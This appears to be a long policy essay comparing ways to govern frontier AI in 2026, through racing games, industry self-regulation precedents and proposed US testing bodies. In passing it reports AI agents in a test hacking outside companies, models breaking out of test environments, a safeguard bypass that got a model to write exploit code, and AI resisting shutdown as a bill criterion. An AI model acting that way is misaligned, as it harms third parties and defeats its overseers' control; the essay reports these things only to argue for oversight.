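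Two games with invented payoffs show how the pressure could work. In each, two developers choose at the same time whether to be careful or fast. The numbers are the payoffs to the developer in the row, and higher is better. The other developer faces the same choices and payoffs.

The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other is careful | Other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3 | 1 |
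| **Fast** | 4 | 2 |

If its rival is careful, a developer gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Both developers therefore go fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Promising to be careful doesn't help, since each developer gains by breaking the promise. Learning that its rival is careful doesn't help either, because a developer still gets more by going fast.

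A penalty can change this. Suppose an inspectorate detects a fast developer with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F*. Against a careful rival, going fast now yields 4 − *pF* on average and care yields 3, so care is the better choice if *pF* exceeds 1. Against a fast rival, going fast yields 2 − *pF* and care yields 1, which gives the same condition. With a penalty of 3, the chance of detection must exceed one in three. With a penalty of 10, it only has to exceed one in ten. A small inspectorate can therefore work if the penalties are large.

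Customers and courts can impose penalties as well as regulators. The argument from reputation and liability is, in effect, that the expected penalty, *pF*, is already greater than 1. That would be easier to believe if outsiders could detect more of what happens inside the companies.

In a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, the payoffs differ in one important way:

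| | Other is careful | Other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 4 | 1 |
| **Fast** | 3 | 2 |

Here a developer that knows its rival is careful prefers to be careful too, since that gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Once both are careful and can see that the other is, neither wants to change, even without the threat of fines. But a developer that expects its rival to go fast will also go fast, since that gives it 2 instead of 1. So two developers that both prefer safety can still end up racing.

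If a developer thinks the other will be careful with probability *q*, the expected value of care is 4*q* + (1 − *q*) and that of speed is 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so care is better when *q* is above one half. At 60%, for instance, care is worth 2.8 and speed 2.6. Evaluators who can credibly report what each company is doing might be enough to raise *q* above one half, even if they have no power to punish anyone.

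### Which game the companies are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. This description fits both games, which differ in whether a developer would still want to race if it knew its rival was being careful.

The administration's statements suggest that the winner of the AI race would take everything, at least where China is the rival. The New Indian Express quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If so, the temptation to race against a careful opponent is very large. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the United States can't pause because China won't. This is a reason against pausing unilaterally,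 but a much weaker one against independent tests or compulsory incident reports, which need not slow anyone down by much.

People who fear losing control of AI see a different payoff, because racing against a careful rival looks foolish if the winner gets a system that nobody can control. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that pacing would be "in everyone's interest", as Axios reported. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt, but by itself it changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

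Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled the race more fully in a preprint that The New Indian Express describes. Their model depends on the gap in capability between two players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and how sure the players are that the prize exists. It produces four situations:

- **Safe Harmony:** both players pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
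- **Trust:** both prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

Trust is essentially the stag hunt, and Preemption has a similar result to the prisoner's dilemma. Subversion has no counterpart in the two tables because it depends on one player being ahead. The newspaper's columnist thinks Amodei assumes Subversion in his essay, with China as the laggard, because he asks for tighter chip controls alongside a slowdown. But in the preprint's model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. If so, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would be more useful than the essay implies.

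LeCun would presumably reject both tables. If the risks are ordinary engineering problems, two fast developers may do no worse than two careful ones, and there is no dilemma to solve. The dispute about institutions is therefore partly a dispute about how dangerous the technology is.

Which game applies may also vary between pairs of competitors. Two American companies whose leaders have both said they would slow down together might be in a stag hunt, while their government treats the race with China as a prisoner's dilemma. When it is unclear which game applies, there is good reason to start by monitoring what developers do. Monitoring may be enough in a stag hunt, and no penalty can work without it in a prisoner's dilemma.

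### Harm to outsiders

Both tables cover only the two developers, who could both be content with an outcome that was terrible for the public. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and neither did Modal Labs, another company that the agents hacked, according to Axios.

This concern is behind the open letter of 13 October, which Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries signed. They argue that current methods can't reliably predict what a model will do, so containment shouldn't depend on the model behaving as its developer intended. They see improving a model's behaviour and building better barriers around it as separate tasks, both necessary. Until the barriers are good enough, they want developers to keep models with strong hacking skills disconnected from outside networks. They consider voluntary commitments insufficient for this and call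 for independent oversight and compulsory reports of containment failures to a new international body, which would eventually publish them.

David Lie of the University of Toronto, one of the signatories, said the group drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). Those conversations show in the text, where the signatories concede that better procedures could have prevented some incidents, which they call "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

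LeCun did not sign, and says the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. He and the signatories disagree less about the causes than the headlines suggest. But if companies neglected standard precautions, that is a reason to make those precautions compulsory, even for people who don't believe AI could cause human extinction. LeCun said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Manufacturers, however, must satisfy a public authority before they can sell a passenger jet for airline service.

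Walsh also uses aviation as his model, because the whole industry learns when investigators study an accident. He adds that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations. Compulsory reporting would also be fairer, because when reporting is optional, a company that discloses its accidents, as OpenAI did, can end up worse off than a rival that doesn't.

Voluntary outside checks also raise questions about independence. The American Conservative reports that Accenture's evaluation contract with Anthropic is worth $1 billion over five years. It also says that METR has received some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine does not show that these ties changed any finding, but they would be awkward in a financial audit, and such conflicts will recur as long as developers choose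 their own evaluators.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

Anthropic and other developers have already dropped or weakened their promises to pause. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* gives a figure of about 52% for how often AI companies keep their promises in general, without naming the research. The figure seems to come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about promises made from 2023 onwards. If so, 52% is an average score on a checklist, not the share of promises kept. Companies would gain marks for publishing a lot and lose them for work they did privately.

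Governments change their policies as well. According to CNA, the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October. That obstructed safety testing, which is a serious argument for letting companies choose their own evaluators. Repealing a statute takes a public vote, but an executive order or an informal instruction gives outsiders hardly more security than a company policy does.

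### The chemical industry's programme

Other industries have tried self-regulation long enough to provide some evidence of its results. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. At the end of the decade the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. In its early years the programme did not require outside verification, and in practice the association did not punish members that fell short.

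Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of a self-regulation program in the chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed roughly 3,600 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. US law required the facilities to report their toxic emissions. They weighted these emissions by how poisonous each chemical was, then compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and line of business. They found that firms with dirtier operations were more likely to join the program. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

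Members weren't a random sample, so the programme may not have caused their slower improvement. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to statistically similar plants owned by non-members. Neither study measured the risk of another Bhopal, and the association later made outside certification compulsory. Still, the two studies make it hard to argue that a shared code with no sanctions reliably improves behaviour.

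Like Responsible Care, the White House Accord has no penalties, and companies with bad records have the most to gain from signing such a document. Researchers were able to discover Responsible Care's disappointing results only because a law required both members and non-members to publish comparable figures. No law requires all AI developers to publish comparable figures on incidents, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for years.

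### The nuclear operators' institute

The nuclear industry is the best case for self-regulation. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the executives' belief that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each company's survival depended on its worst-run competitor.

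The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sent teams of experts, including staff from other utilities, to spend about two weeks inside a plant. They watched people work and then graded the plant. The grades stayed confidential, but chief executives learned how they compared at their annual meeting, which embarrassed those at the bottom. The industry's insurer also took an interest in the results. The system was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a public regulator that could shut a plant down.

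Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures combined, with peer pressure working only after the regulator acted. INPO had criticised the plant privately for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

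Unplanned automatic shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But Rees's book is a case study with no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same period, while operators were also gaining experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
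|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident threatens the others | Partly | Strongly | Partly |
| Firms compete for customers | Yes | Very little | Intensely |
| All the important firms belong | No | Yes | No |
| Outsiders or peers inspect from inside | Not required | Yes | At a few companies, by consent |
| A regulator can stop operations | Under other laws | Yes | No general power in the US |
| Comparable public data on results | Yes, by law | Partly | No |

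Competition is probably the biggest difference between nuclear power and AI. Most American utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies whose prices the states controlled, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor. AI developers sell similar products to the same people, and an engineer on loan from a rival would see trade secrets worth billions of dollars.

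The fear of a shared fate applies better to AI companies, since a worse accident at one could bring restrictions on all of them. The United States mostly lacks a regulator in the background. Nguyen expects the new task force to consider whether the government needs stronger powers over an industry body. Those powers would partly fill the gap, but the body would still have no authority over a Chinese developer that had never joined.

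INPO also had the advantage that people already knew how to run a reactor well. Its first head, a retired admiral from the US Navy's nuclear programme, could borrow the Navy's methods. Nobody has comparable experience in making a very capable AI system do what its developer intends. Computer security is more mature, and both LeCun and the scientists who signed the October letter think that companies failed to apply what was already known. A body like INPO therefore looks feasible now for keeping test environments sealed, but one for model behaviour would have to develop much of what it taught.

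## National bodies that test models and can stop a release

American nuclear operators police one another under a regulator that can shut a plant down. In 2026 company leaders, members of Congress and legal scholars proposed several ways to back AI model testing with a similar power. The proposals differ most in what happens when a model fails its tests, so this section follows one model through each of them.

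Suppose an American company carries out the hypothetical ninety-day training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company earned $20 billion over the past three years and spent $15 billion on AI, and it plans to release the model on 1 June. In early May, testers find that the model can break into software that many hospitals use. The company's safeguards stop most attempts but not all.

### What would happen to the model today

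In the United States, the developer could probably release the model, because Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the voluntary federal review, does not create a licence that officials could refuse.

State laws mainly require developers to publish documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) points out that a company can comply with the California law while disclosing very little, citing xAI's cursory framework as an example. He expects the Illinois audits to deteriorate, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and the state has little capacity to supervise either.

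The European Union has more power. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission would probably know about the hospital model before 1 June, but the developer wouldn't need its approval to go ahead.

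### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has already taken two models off the market without using any of these procedures. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls. The South African news site TechCentral describes this as stretching laws written for physical goods to cover a cloud service.

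Researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic said that less capable models from its rivals could do the same. Because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest, both models stayed offline for 18 days. The company said that the negotiations to restore access had no rules or set procedure.

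Bullock objects that the government was unprepared, relied on powers of doubtful legality and gave the company no due process. He leaves open whether the order was justified, which he thinks depends on whose account of the vulnerability one believes. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company they found inconvenient. In the order's favour, officials acted within days on what they took to be a real danger. A slower procedure would need some emergency power to allow action that quickly.

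### An industry-funded testing body

A month later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that examines American stockbrokers, writes rules for them and can expel them from the business. Brokers have to join FINRA and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

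At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, so the body would receive the hospital model on 2 May at the earliest. It would test the model for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. At this stage the developer could release the model even if the results were bad. Once the tests had proved reliable, Hassabis would make them compulsory, and a developer could no longer deploy a failing model in the American market. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

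AI companies would fund the body that Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has proposed, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would supervise it. The body might also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so.

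Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts the voluntary phase. He said in TechCentral that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because members that broke the rules faced real penalties. Hassabis expects prestige to provide some of that incentive, since an invitation to be tested would mark a company as a frontier developer. Prestige may well bring in the American companies, but it is less likely to bring in a Chinese developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model once it is published.

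The compulsory phase would also need careful legal design. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use government power without supervision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a federal agency would need a chance to review a decision to block a release before the block took effect.

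### Federal testing with and without a veto

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's proposal for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. In an essay, Amodei argues that frontier models now need compulsory testing too, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), he published the essay on 11 June, one day before the government blocked his company's models.

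The detailed version, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and the automation of research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results with each significant release and a wider risk report every six months. An independent evaluator would review the latest risk report and publish its own assessment.

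Anthropic then offers several options for enforcement. Under one, the agency could act only if the developer hadn't done the required work, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. So the hospital model might be on sale for months before the agency had grounds to act, whereas the FAA certifies aircraft before they enter service. Anthropic does say that legislators could start with a lighter system and strengthen it later.

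OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, has a firmer rule about timing. Once the federal testing centre, now called CAISSI, had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISSI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer of the hospital model would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them, and could then release the model on 1 June.

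OpenAI also proposes a legal deadline for each evaluation. If CAISSI missed it, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would prevent a backlog from becoming a de facto ban, but an administration could then end compulsory testing by withholding money from the centre, which is already underfunded. A fairer rule might let the centre extend the deadline once if early results were alarming.

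### Licensed private auditors

In early June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would rely on private auditors, called independent verification organisations, that the federal testing centre would license and oversee, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Large developers would be audited twice a year, and the auditors would be shielded from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

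NetChoice, a technology industry group, complained that the audits could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The centre could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but Bullock found that the draft was unclear about what would happen if the auditor judged the safeguards inadequate, so the hospital model could fail its audit and still go on sale.

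Obernolte and Trahan dealt with this in a successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer. The company in the example is in the top tier, since it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. It would have to retain a licensed auditor who could see its unredacted records at any time.

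If the auditor decides on 10 May that the hospital model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", the auditor has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order issued on 15 May would run for 45 days, until 29 June. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court. A developer that breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

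The power to suspend internal use matters because the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. Developers would also have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it caused no harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says this requirement would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment.

The bill might still not allow an emergency order against the hospital model, because it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For the regular assessments, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion could therefore pass despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is only $10 billion. Many people would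 reject that trade-off, particularly those who would bear the damage without sharing in the benefits.

Another weakness is that officials could raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. If it does, Congress would have to amend the law to cover dangerous models that fall below the thresholds.

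### A commission or a pause

Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes a more conventional regulator. Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, prefers five commissioners to a single head because they would bring more perspectives. The commission could investigate companies, write rules, require reports, impose fines and issue emergency orders. He leaves open whether it should grant licences and whether AI companies should fund it. If it did grant licences, the developer of the hospital model would need permission before releasing it. Even without that power, the commission could stop the release by emergency order, though the developer could probably ask a court to review the order.

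Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. If the pause covered the hospital model, its developer would have had to stop before finishing training.

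The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut the AI down. Some existing models meet the first two. How many models the bill covers would depend largely on whether a model had to meet every criterion or only some. The pause would give companies a reason to want the agency set up quickly, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint they can keep releasing models while the government builds one.

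The table puts the designs side by side. A dash marks a point that the proposal, or the published summary of it, leaves open.

| Design | Models covered | Timing | Tester | If the model fails | Who pays | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Frontier models from any country | Up to 30 days before release | The body itself | Developer decides at first; later, no US release | AI companies | SEC, then courts, if it copies FINRA |
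| Amodei's agency, in Anthropic's detailed version | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, large developers only | With major releases and every six months | Developer, then an independent evaluator | Fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use | Developer, a common fund or government | Fast court review |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The most capable models | Before release, with a deadline | CAISSI | Developer decides and publishes its response | Government | Not needed, as there is no veto |
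| Draft Great American AI Act | Large developers' frontier models | Twice a year | Licensed auditor | No clear remedy | Developer | — |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; auditor for the largest developers | Ongoing | Licensed auditor | Commerce Secretary can suspend it for 45 or 90 days | Developer | Hearing, then courts |
| Sunstein's commission | — | — | — | Emergency order or fine; perhaps no licence | Perhaps AI companies | Courts |
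| Sanders-Casar bill | Advanced AI | Pause until an agency exists | — | No release of superintelligence | — | — |

### Capture by the industry

All of these bodies would need the companies' cooperation, and some would depend on their funding. Wheeler warns, in TechCentral's report, that if only the companies take part, the result will suit them and only let governments appear to be acting. Hassabis would guard against this with an independent majority on the board.

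FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board found that examiners had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's fraud from at least five sources, years before the scheme collapsed. But the SEC, a public agency funded by Congress, also missed Bernard Madoff's much larger fraud despite repeated complaints, so public funding does not guarantee a better inspector. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and after two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee blamed this delegation, among other causes. Anthropic's agency would likewise depend heavily on tests that the developer had run.

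Private auditors have a worse incentive than a single industry-funded body, because a developer that dislikes one auditor can hire another. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones to companies at random, with their fees paid from a common fund. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence for this from a two-year experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories ordinarily chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited then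 cut pollution.

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their auditors. An auditor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent. These checks are useful, but a model's flaws may take years to emerge, and the auditor's next contract comes up much sooner. Assigning auditors to developers at random would be an inexpensive improvement.

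### Political misuse

A body that can stop a dangerous release can also punish a company that has displeased the president. OpenAI's blueprint carries the least risk of this because CAISSI would have no veto, although a hostile evaluation could still frighten customers. Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on a short list of violations, rather than on its own view of the risk, and would hold equally capable models to the same standard. In one option, the agency would have to go to court for every remedy. Because courts can be slow in an emergency, the framework also allows temporary orders that lapse unless a judge upholds them.

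Sunstein would prefer his commission to be independent of the president, but he thinks recent Supreme Court decisions probably rule that out. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss its members without good cause, but nobody could enforce that promise.

Hassabis's body would be formally separate from the administration but, as TechCentral notes, it would leave the powers behind the Fable 5 order unchanged, so a developer could pass every test and still receive an export-control letter. Of these designs, only the FRONTIER Act clearly tries to prevent this. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary, who issued the June order, would still be in charge, but he would have to give written reasons, defend them at a hearing and send every order to Congress. He might try to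 avoid the limit by giving a different reason for an export control, and the courts would then have to decide whether that reason was a pretext.

### Expert staff

The people best able to test frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them than in government. An industry-funded body could come closer to matching those salaries, which is probably the best practical argument for Hassabis's plan. OpenAI proposes giving CAISSI special hiring powers, competitive pay, temporary postings for outside researchers and access to classified computers. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its current budget.

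The FRONTIER Act looks weaker here. A LessWrong post is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill assigns implementation to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and Trahan's summary mentions no budget. Yet the Under Secretary would have to write rules within 180 days for safety frameworks, for licensing auditors and for deciding when a modified model counts as new.

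Bullock sees the shortage as a reason for Congress to set up an office now, even if it performs badly at first, because he argues that expertise takes years to build and only the federal government could handle a serious AI emergency. His argument is persuasive for an office that collects incident reports, where early mistakes would do little harm, but less so for one that issues licences, because inexperienced staff could approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence in it. OpenAI's phased approach, in which an office takes on new duties only when it has the people and money to perform them, avoids that mistake but takes longer. A pause like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill would give the agency time to recruit, but the whole industry would have to wait while it did.

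### State laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. The Great American AI Act draft would have pre-empted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Obernolte and Trahan defended this in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that AI risks cross state lines and that people's protection shouldn't depend on where they live.

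Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good. Because courts tend to look at what a law does rather than how it is worded, he expected the clause to override many state laws beyond the three on catastrophic risk, including Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also have stopped states from responding to new dangers until 2029, although they had so far found it much easier than Congress to pass laws.

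The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers only in the areas it regulates itself, which are transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting. OpenAI's proposal would also override state laws on frontier safety once a full federal system was in place. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework, and would still let people sue developers under state law. Sunstein's notes don't mention the states. The voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan would leave state laws in place, since a private body can't override a statute.

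### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reported that they would introduce many AI bills in January, after the Republican Congress had declined to restrict the technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged strong legislation much more likely than before.

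Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 senators and at least 250 of 435 representatives after their victory. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united party would need four Republican votes. Overriding President Trump's veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. The administration has opposed binding safety rules, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would be no "FDA for AI", meaning no agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

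The FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties and was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The election may also have undermined the compromise behind the bill, in which Obernolte accepted federal oversight in return for overriding state laws, which he had long wanted. Broad pre-emption of state laws is now unlikely, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), because Democrats generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee responsible, opposes overriding the states with a comprehensive AI law. Without pre-emption, the bill could lose some of the Republicans it needs.

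Democrats also disagree among themselves. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals ranging from technical standards to federal charters for AI companies, like those banks have. Cantwell's plan includes enforceable standards and independent audits before release, which would come closer to stopping the hospital model in time than Anthropic's six-monthly reports.

Money may be easier to obtain than new powers. Wiblin suggests putting proper funding for CAISSI into a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Congress can also summon company executives and officials to testify under oath. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that the election didn't rescind the June order, so the voluntary federal review will continue meanwhile. Hassabis's standards body,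 which he wanted running before the end of 2026, could also begin work without Congress, but it would need a statute to keep the hospital model off the market.

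## National bodies that set priorities

A priority-setting body can't keep a model off the market. If one concluded that protecting hospital computers was the most urgent thing a government could do about AI, no hospital would be safer until the legislature voted money, an agency issued an order or a developer changed its plans. Such a body's value therefore depends on how its conclusions reach the people who can act on them.

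### From a mandate to a decision

A national body's mandate sets its subject, deadline and budget. Once its members are chosen, they collect evidence. Most bodies can only request it, but some can use subpoenas to compel people to testify and hand over documents. The members then deliver their recommendations to a president, a minister or a legislature. In some systems the recipient must reply, but usually it can ignore the report.

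Four kinds of body take different routes through these steps:

- An **executive task force** consists mainly of officials whom the head of government has picked. Members who run agencies can carry out some of their own recommendations at once. The head of government can also ignore the task force or dissolve it.
- A **legislative commission** gets its mandate from a statute. Leaders of both parties usually share the appointments, and the commission normally closes after it reports. It may have subpoena power, but it needs the legislature to pass its larger proposals.
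- A **defence planning committee** brings together senior officers and civilian officials to plan for one ministry. It can see secrets and influence a large budget, but it has little to do with hospitals or jobs.
- A **standing council** stays in place for years, so it can revise its advice and check what happened to the last set.

Britain's Climate Change Committee, a standing council in another field, shows how a law can require a government to respond to its advisers. The committee reports to Parliament every year on the country's progress in cutting emissions, and ministers must publish a response by a fixed date. Ministers may set a national emissions limit that differs from the committee's advice, but they must explain why.

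### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an executive task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, whose office oversees federal hiring. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and names two outside participants, former AI czar David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

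The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That gave it 120 days to report, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by the news site Semafor. Its report to Trump is therefore due by 12 February 2027 and must cover the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation, among other things. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The published accounts mention no requirement for either of them to reply or to release the report.

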